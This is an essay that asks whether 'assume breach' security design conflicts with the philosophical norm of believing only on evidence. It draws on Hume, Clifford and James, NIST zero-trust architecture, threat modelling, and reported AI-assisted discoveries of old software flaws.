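# Assume-breach security and the demand for evidence

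## Two rules that seem to conflict

Assume breach is the computer security practice of designing and running a system as though an attacker is inside it, or soon will be, even without any sign of one. It seems to conflict with a much older rule from philosophy, the evidential norm, which says that people should believe things only on evidence, and only as strongly as the evidence warrants. Whether the two are compatible also matters outside computer security, because some developers of AI models now argue that a model is safe to use even if it is working against them, and their argument starts from a threat that may not have been observed.

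Suppose a firm runs the payroll for a few hundred other companies. Its servers log every login, file transfer and outside connection. The engineers have searched those logs and found no intruder, and neither did an outside team that repeated the search. The engineers still design the system as if an intruder were already inside. Anyone using a laptop on the office network has to prove who they are each time they ask for a file. The mail server has no route to the payroll database, so an intruder who takes over the mail server can't use it to reach the database. Nobody can alter the backups from the main network. These measures cost money and slow people down, and eventually the finance director asks whether there is any evidence of a break-in, and the engineers have to say there is none.

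These engineers are following a recognized principle. The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026), a guide to designs that don't grant access based on network location, includes "assume breach" as an operating principle alongside "never trust, always verify". According to Computer Weekly, the agency wants security teams to operate and defend their systems as if an adversary were already inside.

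### What the finance director is asking

The director's question conflates several things that security people distinguish. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of the definitions in its own and related documents. The usual definition in its *vulnerability* entry is a weakness in a system, or in its procedures, controls or implementation, that a threat source could exploit or trigger. One version in the same entry is limited to a "known weakness". The wider definition is more useful, because under the narrower one an undiscovered flaw would not count, and it would be a contradiction to say that the firm's software has vulnerabilities its engineers don't know about.

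NIST's first definition of *attack* is malicious activity that attempts to collect, disrupt, degrade or destroy a system's resources or information. Because an attempt is enough, the firm could face attacks every hour without suffering a breach, which requires somebody to get in. NIST defines an *adversary* as a person, group, organization or government that conducts harmful activities or intends to. The *Risk Lexicon* (US Department of Homeland Security [DHS], 2010) gives nearly the same definition and adds in a note that an adversary can be hypothetical, for training, exercises or red teaming (in which colleagues play the attacker). So in ordinary professional usage, a firm can plan against an adversary without asserting that one exists.

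Clean logs are some evidence that no adversary is inside the firm's network, but they are hardly any evidence about who wants to get in and almost none about undiscovered flaws in the software.

"Evidence" needs pinning down too, and philosophers do not agree on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) lists some who think of demonstrative proof, others who think of probability, and others for whom evidence is anything that belief responds to. For the firm, a workable sense is that a fact is evidence for a claim if it makes the claim more likely to be true than it would otherwise be. This leaves out something that weighs heavily in security, namely how bad a breach would be. A theft of the payroll data might ruin the firm, but the ruin does not make it any more likely that the theft has happened. (A rich target may attract more thieves, and that would be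 evidence. The harm by itself isn't.)

Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. DHS describes the standard way of revising one, named after Thomas Bayes: start with a prior probability, then modify it in the light of what you observe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before looking at the logs the engineers give a credence of 0.10 to there being an intruder. Suppose also that a review of the logs would catch an intruder half the time and never raises a false alarm. The review finds nothing. The chance that there is an intruder whom the review missed was 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the chance that there was no intruder at all was 0.90. The new credence in an intruder is

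0.05 / (0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.053.

The clean logs have roughly halved the credence that there is an intruder, to 0.053. Someone with that credence does not, in any ordinary sense, believe that there is an intruder, but would be unwise to stake the company on there being none.

### Hume's rule and Clifford's

The classic statement of the evidential norm comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748): a wise man "proportions his belief to the evidence". Hume's eventual target is testimony about miracles, but he begins with the weather. Someone who expects a better week in June than in December reasons well, and has still reasoned well if June turns out wet. Experience supports some expectations more firmly than others, so assurance should come in degrees to match. A hundred instances on one side and fifty on the other give only a "doubtful expectation", while a hundred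 against one give a fairly strong assurance. If every instance counts equally, those are credences of about 0.67 and 0.99. (Hume himself proposes subtracting the smaller number from the larger. Taken literally that can't be right, since 100 against 50 and 50 against none both leave 50, and the second is surely the stronger case.)

Hume's rule allows the engineers to think a breach is possible. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.05 in a breach, then they should have a credence of 0.05. It would be a mistake for them to have a credence of 0.9, or for a finance director to have a credence of zero.

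The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford gave the stricter version in *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). He opens with a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old, poorly built ship that has often needed repairs. People have suggested to the owner that the ship may not be seaworthy, which troubles him, and he considers an expensive overhaul. He talks himself out of it by reasoning that the ship has come home safely from many voyages, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. He ends up sincerely convinced that the ship is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

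Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of those deaths, even though his belief was sincere, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes that the ship arrives safely, on this voyage and for years afterwards. The owner is just as guilty, he argues, because his guilt depends on how he came by the belief and not on whether it was true. From this Clifford draws his general rule that it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls the rule a moralized version of evidentialism, the view that belief ought to follow evidence. For Clifford, a badly founded belief is a mistake in reasoning that also wrongs other people, who have to live with what the believer does and who pick up the believer's careless habits.

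Clifford's demand for evidence also applies to the finance director's belief that the firm is safe. The shipowner Clifford condemns felt safe too, and his best argument was that nothing had gone wrong so far. A director who points to years of clean logs and says the engineers should stop behaving as though there were an intruder is making much the same argument. It may be a good one, depending on whether the logs would have shown an intruder. If nobody at the firm has checked, the director's confidence is as unjustified as the shipowner's.

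Worried people can break the rule too, as in Clifford's second story. On an island, some of the inhabitants belong to an unpopular religion. A rumour spreads that they are using unfair means to teach children their doctrines, even stealing children from their families. A group of agitators publishes accusations against named citizens and does its best to wreck their careers. A commission investigates and finds the accused innocent, on evidence that the agitators could easily have obtained. As with his first story, Clifford says that the accusers would have had no right to their belief even if the accused had been guilty. An engineer with nothing more than general unease who tells the board that there is an intruder in the network, or names a colleague as the culprit, is in the same position as the agitators.

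So Clifford would ask the firm, given logs of unknown quality, to hold off on both beliefs and keep looking. That is reasonable advice about belief, but it doesn't settle the network design, because while the firm looks, it either has a barrier in front of the payroll database or does not.

### James's objection

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), thought Clifford's rule much too timid. He argues that our two aims as thinkers, to find truth and to avoid error, can conflict, since someone who believes nothing will never believe a falsehood but will miss many truths. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. James allows people to believe ahead of the evidence when a choice is living (both hypotheses have some appeal), forced (we can't avoid choosing) and momentous, and "cannot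 by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". On questions about nature, where the facts don't depend on what we think, he is close to Clifford and recommends waiting for the evidence.

James's permission does not obviously extend to the engineers. Their choice is forced and certainly momentous, but whether somebody is inside the network is a question of fact that the firm can investigate, if imperfectly. If the permission did extend to them, it would also let the finance director choose hope, since James asks what proof there is that "dupery through hope" is so much worse than dupery through fear, and wants to leave the choice to the individual. James defends a person's right to choose their own form of risk when their own stake is large enough, but much of the risk here falls on the people whose bank details are in the database, as the shipowner's fell on the emigrants.

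### Three premises

The case against the engineers can now go into three premises:

1. People should believe something only if they have sufficient evidence for it.
2. The engineers treat the system as breached, and they have no evidence of a breach.
3. To treat something as so is to believe it.

The second and third premises imply that the engineers believe in a breach without evidence. With the first premise added, it follows that they are irrational and, for Clifford, also blameworthy. The argument is valid, so anyone who thinks the engineers are behaving sensibly has to reject or amend at least one premise, and there are objections to each.

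James rejects the first. The moderate evidentialists described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy take a milder course and allow exceptions to it. They might let someone believe on thin evidence that there is still milk in the fridge, but hold a military pilot to the strict standard about whether a building is a legitimate target. This doesn't help the engineers much, because the exceptions are for cases where little is at stake, and a lot is at stake with a payroll database.

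The second premise is wrong to say that the engineers have "no evidence". They have found no trace of an intruder in their own logs, but other evidence can bear on the question. Clifford himself allows people to infer what they have not observed from what they have, provided that they assume the unknown is like the known. Astronomers, for example, believe that there is hydrogen in the sun because sunlight shows the same bright lines as hydrogen in a laboratory. The engineers may likewise reason from what has happened at other firms. The strength of that inference depends on the record, but it probably won't justify believing that *this* firm has an intruder. If investigators had found intruders in five out of a hundred similar firms with clean logs, the engineers would have grounds for a credence of about 0.05, but they are building as though it were 1.

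The remaining premise, the third, looks the weakest. It holds that whoever acts in a certain way has the belief to match. Clifford says that nobody can sever a belief from the action it suggests, and that a belief with no influence at all on conduct is not really a belief. It doesn't follow that every action has a matching belief. People who insure their houses against fire do not believe that the houses will burn down. James comes closer to supporting the premise, since he measures how live a hypothesis is by a person's willingness to act on it, and says that willingness to act irrevocably is, for practical purposes, belief. But in lesser cases he finds only "some believing tendency", as with a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis and believes it to that extent.

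Some of Clifford's other remarks count against the premise. He imagines the shipowner saying he is perfectly certain that the ship is sound but still feels obliged to have her examined, and he calls this attitude right as far as it goes. Later he describes a duty "to act upon probabilities" where the evidence does not justify belief, because people get better evidence by acting and watching the results. Some of the firm's precautions fit that description well. If there is an intruder, an alarm on a server that no honest employee has any reason to open will sometimes produce evidence that is missing from the logs.

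The engineers also don't disconnect machines, call the police or warn their clients that afternoon, as they would if they really believed that a thief was in the payroll system. They assume a breach when they design the network, but not when they decide whom to call. This looks more like what philosophers call acceptance than belief. To accept a proposition is to take it as a premise for some decision, whether or not one believes it.

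But dropping the third premise creates a problem. The evidential norm is a rule about belief, so if the engineers' assumption is not a belief, the norm does not apply to it, and it is not clear what rule does. Clifford's agitators could have protested that they never believed the charges and were only assuming them. One of the firm's engineers could propose to assume that the entire staff works for a foreign intelligence service, or that an attacker can read every encrypted message the firm sends. The finance director could hardly object that there is no evidence for this, having already paid for defences against an intruder whom nobody has found. What justifies the engineers in assuming a breach, and what prevents the same reasoning from excusing any fear at all?

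## What assuming a breach commits engineers to

The finance director needs to know exactly what the engineers are assuming before she can judge it, but security people word the assumption in ways that don't all mean the same thing. Some wordings imply that an intruder is probably inside, while others are only instructions for how to build systems. The idea is also much older than computer networks.

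### From codebooks to zero trust

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for years. The second, as quoted in English in Gantmann and Akhawe's *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, is that the system "may without inconvenience fall into enemy hands". By the system he meant the tables, code dictionaries and machines, but not the key, the short secret that correspondents agree on and can change. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern rule that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of keys, and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

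Kerckhoffs argued that if too many people carry a system that has to stay secret, it could be exposed in any battle that one of them fights in. Nobody needed to conjure up "imaginary phantoms" or suspect junior staff of taking bribes, he wrote. He also knew that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake two towns. This was evidence about how armies lose their secrets. Kerckhoffs had no evidence about the whereabouts of the French army's code dictionary, and he did not argue that an enemy already had it.

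Gantmann and Akhawe think that people who cite the principle often forget the requirement that correspondents be able to change the key. If a spy steals a key, the correspondents can agree on another. An army that depends on a secret dictionary has to print a new one and get it to everybody. (Kerckhoffs himself warned against counting on key changes in the middle of a long campaign.)

The American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), turned the rule into a mathematical premise. He assumes that "the enemy knows the system being used", including how likely each key is, but not which key the sender chose. He says this serves "to delineate sharply the opponent's knowledge". Shannon gives two replies to the objection that real enemies often don't know the system. First, the assumption gives the enemy less knowledge than it seems to. If the enemy is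 unsure which of three ciphers a message is in, the mathematician can count the choice of cipher as part of the key. Second, the assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", since users must expect the enemy to find out their system eventually.

Companies long built their networks to keep intruders out, with few barriers inside. An old saying in the trade was that a network should be like an M&M, with a hard crunchy outside and a soft chewy centre. A firewall kept the internet out, and anyone who got past it could reach nearly everything. According to Forrester's *Developing a Framework to Improve Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), which the research firm submitted to NIST, this design assumed that an intruder was unlikely to get lasting access or to be able to move from area to area once inside. A firm that left its internal network open was therefore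 relying on factual claims about attackers, just as a firm that assumes a breach does.

The Forrester report *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010) describes people who proved that premise wrong. Philip Cummings worked on the help desk of a company that supplied software to credit bureaus, so he had their passwords. Criminals offered him $60 for each credit report. He left the job in 2000, but a laptop he had programmed kept downloading reports for his partners until 2002. The bureaus never noticed. One of their customers, Ford Motor Credit, discovered the theft from its bills and consumers' complaints, after the gang had stolen about 30,000 identities. Cynthia Whitehead's fraud is closer to the payroll firm's business. She marked more than a dozen former employees as current in her company's records, arranged for them to be paid, and collected about $300,000 over three years. Both used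 access their employers had given them, so a stronger firewall would not have helped.

Kindervag's remedy, which he named zero trust, was to treat the internal network as no safer than the internet and to "assume that all traffic is threat traffic until it is verified". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), issued as NIST Special Publication 800-207, is the standard account of how to do this. Rose and colleagues note that the idea predates the name. The US Department of Defense had already worked on securing individual transactions instead of the perimeter, and in 2004 the Jericho Forum publicized the case against trusting people because of where they are on a network.

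Official wordings of the assumption differ in strength. Rose and colleagues write in their introduction that zero trust models "assume that an attacker is present in the environment". Later they write, more carefully, that a firm's devices should "act as if an attacker is present". In its 2026 *Primer*, the NSA tells organizations to operate "under the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment", but it also describes a mindset in which users, devices and traffic "may be compromised". The strongest wording is on the NSA's web page *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines*, where the assumption is that a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred", and a finance director could reasonably ask for evidence of that.

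### Four claims in one slogan

People who say "assume breach" may have any of these in mind:

1. The system contains some vulnerability that its defenders don't know about.
2. An attacker is inside the system now.
3. Engineers should design the system so that an intruder could do little harm.
4. Testers should start their attacks from inside the system.

The statements about the unknown vulnerability and the present attacker are factual claims. Their truth doesn't depend on what the firm decides to do, and the evidential norm applies to anyone who believes them. The statements about design and testing are instructions, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false. The firm still needs reasons to follow them. When the finance director asks whether there is any evidence of a break-in, he or she is asking only about the present attacker.

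The two factual claims can come apart. A server may have an undiscovered flaw that no attacker has ever found, and Whitehead needed no flaw at all, because she had a valid login. The claim about a present attacker is also much easier to get wrong, since it is about one network on one day. With a credence of 0.053 in an intruder, the firm's engineers ought to reject the statement that a breach of their own network "has likely already occurred". The word "inevitable" is easier to defend, because it has no date attached. Suppose the chance of a break-in is 5 per cent in any year, and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. Then the chance of at least one break-in over twenty years is

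1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The 5 per cent is invented, and a probability of 0.64 is still well below certainty, but the calculation shows how an assumption can be reasonable "in the long run", as Shannon put it, even if it isn't reasonable now.

Designing for a breach makes sense only if a break-in is a real possibility, the barriers reduce the harm, and their cost is bearable. It doesn't require an attacker to be in the network today. If the engineers knew for certain that the network was clean this afternoon, they would still have good reason to separate the mail server from the payroll database, because someone could break in later.

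To test from inside, the firm gives its testers an ordinary employee's laptop and password on the first morning and watches how far they get. Testers who have to break in from the internet, and fail, teach the firm only about its outer defenses. The firm can run the inside test without believing that a real intruder is present, because the testers play that role. If they can read salary records by midday, the firm has found a weakness in its network that it could not have found from its clean logs.

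### How NIST's design decides one request

Rose and colleagues describe the premise of zero trust as the idea that trust "is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". They compare the older arrangement to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security checkpoint can move among the gates and is trusted. Their design moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting.

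It has three main components. A policy engine grants or refuses each request. A policy administrator carries out the decision. A policy enforcement point, which can be a gateway directly in front of a database, opens or blocks the connection. Suppose one of the firm's payroll clerks wants to open the payroll database on a Monday morning.

1. A program on the clerk's laptop picks up the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. At this stage the laptop has no connection to the database.
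2. The engine collects information about the request. It checks how the clerk has proved who they are, whether the laptop belongs to the firm and has the latest security fixes, and what the database requires of its users. It may also draw on records of the clerk's usual behaviour and on reports of attacks elsewhere.
3. The engine applies a rule. Under one kind of rule the request has to meet every condition on a list. Under another, the engine works out a score and compares it with a threshold set for that database.
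4. If the request passes, the administrator sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and the gateway. The permission covers the payroll database and nothing else. If the score is too low, the engine refuses, or lets the clerk read records but not change them.
5. Checks continue during the session. The administrator closes the channel when the clerk has finished, when the session times out, or when there is a security alert.

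Rose and colleagues leave the weights in the score to each organization. Suppose the firm rates each kind of evidence from 0 to 1, gives proof of identity a weight of 0.5, the state of the laptop 0.3 and usual behaviour 0.2, and sets the threshold at 0.8. The clerk on Monday morning might score

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.93,

and gets in. A thief who has the clerk's password, and tries it at three in the morning from an unknown laptop, might score

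0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50,

and doesn't. Both presented the same password, so the rest of the evidence made the difference.

This is close to what Hume asked for. The firm extends trust in degrees, according to the evidence, and withdraws it when the evidence changes. If the engine treated every request as an attacker's, it would have to turn away the clerk as well. Engineers apply the assumption earlier, when they decide what will count as sufficient evidence. Being on the office network may still count as evidence (an organization can refuse requests from abroad, for example), but it is no longer enough by itself.

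Administrators choose the weights behind the score, then adjust them during what Rose and colleagues call a "tuning" phase, so that the rules are enforced without blocking legitimate work. A score of 0.93 is therefore not a credence, and it doesn't mean that 93 per cent of such requests are honest. If a firm chooses its weights badly, it will trust the wrong people even when it has collected its evidence carefully.

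Rose and colleagues concede that, even with this design, an attacker with an employee's credentials and company laptop may still reach whatever that employee can reach. They recommend having the engine take recent history into account. If someone in human resources normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, the engine could raise an alert when the number passes 100. A patient thief would avoid the alert by staying at 30. If the payroll firm holds records on 60,000 people, copying them all at that rate would take 2,000 working days, or about eight years, whereas on an open network it might take one night. That limits the harm, but the thief would still have 7,500 people's bank details by the end of the first year.

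### A threat model for the firm

So far the attacker has changed to suit each example, from a thief with a password to an intruder on the mail server. A threat model defines the attacker in advance. It states what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker can and cannot do. Shannon's premise covered only what the enemy knows.

The usual place to begin is with the assets. The NSA advises designers to protect their critical data and services first and then secure every path to them. Next comes the adversary, because a bored employee and a criminal gang want different things and can afford different methods. After that the engineers list what the adversary can do, which takes some practice in thinking like one (security people call this the security mindset). Finally they write down where those abilities stop. A short model for the payroll firm might read:

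- The firm protects its clients' payroll records and bank details, its ability to pay the right people, and its backups.
- The adversary is a criminal group that wants money, has months to spare, and may have bribed or tricked one employee.
- The firm assumes that this group knows the design of the network, controls one employee's laptop and password, can read and alter traffic on the office network, and can exploit one undiscovered flaw in any single server.
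- The firm declines to assume that the group can break standard encryption without the key, that it controls two administrators at once, that the whole staff is working for it, or that it can reach the backup copy in the vault of another company.

The firm does not assume that the group can read anything encrypted, and this omission matters as much as the assumptions it does make. If the group could, the channel in the clerk's Monday session would hide nothing from someone listening on the office network, and moving servers apart would not fix that. The firm leaves this assumption out because cryptographers attack the standard ciphers in public and report what they find. (Kerckhoffs wanted the same openness and urged the army to accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were free to copy.) The omission is a judgement about the present state of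 cryptography, and the engineers should revise the model if someone reports a practical attack on a cipher the firm uses.

The limit on administrators has a different basis. Rose and colleagues point out that anyone who can change the policy engine's rules could make unapproved changes or a bad mistake. The payroll firm can deal with one such person by requiring a colleague to approve every change, but two administrators working together would defeat that. It might require three signatures, but each extra signature slows the work, and eventually the firm runs out of administrators. Rose and colleagues mention an extreme version of this trade-off, in which an organization cuts a resource off from the network and makes people use a terminal connected directly to the resource. They consider this disproportionate in most cases.

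Writing the threat model down also gives the finance director something definite to argue with. Anyone who wants the firm to plan for two corrupt administrators can propose changing the model, and others can ask what the change would cost and why they should take the threat seriously. A proposal to assume that the entire staff works for a foreign intelligence service would face the same questions. Writing the firm's assumptions down makes them visible but doesn't show that they are right.

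### An attacker who controls everything

One of the engineers might find the model too optimistic and propose a stronger one, in which the attacker controls every laptop and server, the gateways, the policy engine, the logs, the backups and all the administrators' accounts. This looks like the most cautious assumption.

If engineers assume that the attacker controls the whole system, they have no reason to build any barriers. Every request gets the answer the attacker wants, the logs contain whatever the attacker has left in them, and the attacker can open a barrier in front of the payroll database. The firm's total loss is *L* + *c*, where *L* is the loss when the attacker takes everything and *c* is the cost of the barriers. Since *L* is the same whichever barriers the firm chooses, an engineer who took this assumption seriously would have to advise it to spend nothing on them.

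Shannon describes the same limit for ciphers, whose secrecy depends entirely on something the enemy lacks. He observes that a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because an enemy who knows the system then has the same information as the intended reader.

So "an attacker is inside" must mean that the attacker holds some part of the system, and the engineers' task is to keep the other parts secure. They can take the parts one at a time, asking whether the payroll database is still safe if the attacker has the mail server, a clerk's laptop, or the policy administrator itself. Rose and colleagues treat the last case as a real weakness, since a compromised policy administrator could open resources that the rules would keep closed. They want every configuration change logged and open to audit. The log is only useful here if the attacker can't rewrite it, so the payroll firm would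 keep a copy on a machine that the policy administrator can't control. Assuming the loss of one component has led to a specific measure. A system of ten components has ten such cases, and 45 more in which two fail together, which is a lot of work but not impossible. The single case in which all ten fail leads to no such measure.

Attackers do sometimes take over an entire network. Engineers can leave this worst case out of the network's design and still accept that it could happen, because the firm can prepare for it in other ways. It can buy insurance, keep clean machines in storage for rebuilding, and hold less data, since attackers can't steal records the firm has already deleted. Each of these precautions works because something is still out of the attacker's reach.

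In its own model, the firm makes the much more modest assumption that an attacker can exploit one undiscovered flaw in one server. Whether that assumes too much or too little depends on how common such flaws are and how often attackers find them first.

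## The evidence that unknown attacks exist

The payroll firm's threat model includes a flaw that its engineers have never seen. Clifford would let them believe in it, as he lets us believe there is hydrogen in the sun, provided that discoveries elsewhere are a fair guide to what remains undiscovered in their own system. So the engineers need to know how often other software has turned out to contain flaws that everyone had missed, and how often attackers have stayed in other networks unnoticed. The evidence for unknown flaws is much better than the evidence for unnoticed intruders.

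### Old flaws in well-tested software

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, written for the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had unusual access to records of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's makers don't know about. The records ran from 2002 to 2016, and according to Federal Times the public still didn't know about 40 per cent of the flaws. Their average life expectancy was 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE (2017) in *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time*. The median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit (code that uses the flaw to attack) was 22 days.

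A company that ran one of those programs could be open to attack for years while its engineers did everything right and had no sign of a problem. But the average may not hold for flaws in general. The records came from a vulnerability research group, so they cover flaws that skilled people had already found, and they don't show how many flaws a typical program has. The figures are also out of date, because AI models have become very good at finding old flaws.

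Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe one such search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, using a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They gave copies of the model a program's source code, pointed each copy to a different file, and asked for a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and many of these flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest let an attacker crash machines over the network. It had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

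A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to read video files, shows how a mistake can survive so long. One common video format divides each frame into slices. FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to, and it uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice yet". Ordinary videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so this does no harm. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, and one of them will really be number 65,535. FFmpeg then mistakes an empty entry for part of that slice, writes data outside the memory it should be using, and crashes. The mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the code in 2010 made it a vulnerability. Every human reviewer and automated test since then had missed it, in one of the most thoroughly tested programs in the world. (Carlini and colleagues don't rate it as critical, and think it would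 be hard to turn into a working attack.)

Other searches have had similar results. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) covers flaws in software that encrypts a lot of internet traffic. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in the project behind most server firmware, the software that starts a server up, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The payroll firm may well run both OpenSSL and the affected firmware.

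The largest count is in Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had found 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94 per cent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them. If most of the other reports are correct, a few people now know of thousands of flaws that are still present in software that others are using.

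Anthropic sells the model that does the finding, which is a reason to be careful with these numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked an earlier version of the records and found that they didn't add up. Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. The model rated 91.5 per cent of a set of flaws as high or critical in severity, while maintainers put only 51.3 per cent of them that high. When the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at five reports, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. (Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, so it isn't a neutral party either.)

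If the curl result were typical and only one report in five was right, there would still be about 1,000 real flaws in 680 projects. Anyone can check the ones that maintainers have fixed, without relying on Anthropic, by comparing the old and new versions of the public code. Garrity's criticism is a good reason to distrust the total and the severity ratings, but it barely weakens the claim that well-tested software contains old flaws.

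### Some flaw, but no particular one

None of this evidence shows where the engineers' own flaw is. But the claim that a system has some flaw can have a very different probability from the claim that it has a particular one. The finance director might confuse the two and say that until the engineers can point to a flaw, they have no evidence that one exists.

Suppose the firm's system has 500 components, counting programs, libraries and drivers, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious undiscovered flaw, independently of the others. The chance that all 500 are sound is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. So the chance of at least one flaw is

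1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The engineers can be 99 per cent sure that any given component has no flaw and still be 99.3 per cent sure that there is a flaw somewhere, because small chances of error add up over 500 components. Philosophers call a version of this the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book but still apologizes in the preface for the errors it must contain. The engineers' credences are consistent, though philosophers disagree about whether the author's beliefs are.

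The 1 per cent figure is based on another test by Carlini and colleagues, who ran the model on roughly a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that automatically and continuously tests security-critical software. The model made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in data. It caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories and took complete control of ten fully patched targets. If those ten were in ten different projects, the model found the worst kind of flaw in about 1 per cent of projects, and a second attempt might have found more. However, taking over a program in a test is easier than attacking it inside a working system, where other defences may get in the way.

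The result depends on the chance of a flaw in each component and on whether the flaws are independent. With a chance of 0.1 per cent per component, the chance of at least one flaw falls to about 39 per cent. It would also be about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) if the 500 components were really 50 groups of ten, each group built on the same code and sharing its flaws. A firm that runs a few small, carefully written programs could reasonably doubt that it has a serious flaw, but a payroll firm with servers, browsers, databases and office software from dozens of suppliers would find that doubt hard to justify.

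### Estimating what testers have not found

Testers can also use their own results to estimate what they have missed. One common testing method is fuzzing, which feeds a program millions of randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. If a day of fuzzing produces no crash, the program may be sound, or the testers may have stopped too early. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a way of judging this from ecologists, who can't catch every insect in a rainforest but want to know how likely the next one is to be a new species.

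The Good–Turing estimate, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces through Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher machine, gives a surprisingly simple answer. If *n* is the number of insects caught and *f*₁ is the number of species caught exactly once, then the chance that the next insect belongs to a new species is about

*f*₁ / *n*.

The reason is that if the same insects were caught in a random order, the last one would be a new species only if no other insect in the catch belonged to its species. *f*₁ insects meet that condition, and each of the *n* insects is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one is new is *f*₁/*n*. The chance for the next insect should be about the same. With 1,000 insects and 30 species seen once, that is about 3 per cent.

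In software testing, the insects are inputs and the species are routes through the program's code. Böhme fuzzed libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, he had found no crashes, and 447 routes had turned up exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new route was therefore 447 / 63,600,000, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 routes had turned up exactly once, and the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. A crash that the testers haven't seen must lie on a route they haven't seen, so the chance that the next input causes such a crash can't be higher than the chance that it takes a new route.

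The chance is tiny for each input, but programs handle a lot of inputs. At the 24-hour figure, the chance that at least one of the next million random inputs takes a new route is about 53 per cent. Most new routes are harmless, so the chance of a crash is probably much lower.

The estimate can also be far too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that when testers count pieces of code instead of whole routes, a single input can reach a thousand new pieces at once. In their example, the hundredth run raises the number of pieces seen only once from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability. They instead count the runs that reach at least one piece seen only once. The example has three such runs, so the estimate becomes 3/100. In tests on real programs, this method's typical error was a fifth of the original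 method's.

Neither method protects the firm from an attacker who isn't guessing at random. Böhme says the estimate covers only the inputs the fuzzer can generate. A fuzzer that makes small changes to ordinary videos may never produce a frame with 65,536 slices, but an attacker who has read the code needs to build only one. Testers could therefore have fuzzed FFmpeg until the estimate was close to zero without finding the flaw.

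In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) goes further and argues that we must assume exploitable flaws in any sufficiently large software system. One of his examples is seL4, a small operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of mathematical proof that it kept information separate as intended, but the proof didn't cover timing. Four years later, researchers discovered the Spectre attack, which infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes to run operations.

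Böhme also appeals to theorems showing that no method can settle every question about what every program will do. Some short programs are still easy to check completely, and the theorems alone don't show that the payroll firm's software has a flaw. Nobody can prove a real system invulnerable, but that only means the engineers can't be certain their software has no flaws. To conclude that it is probably flawed, they need the record of old flaws in tested software.

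### How long intruders go unnoticed

A flaw does no harm until somebody exploits it. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that, in the first half of 2026, attackers were no more or less likely to exploit AI-discovered flaws than other flaws. So the thousands of new discoveries are poor evidence that anybody is inside the firm's network.

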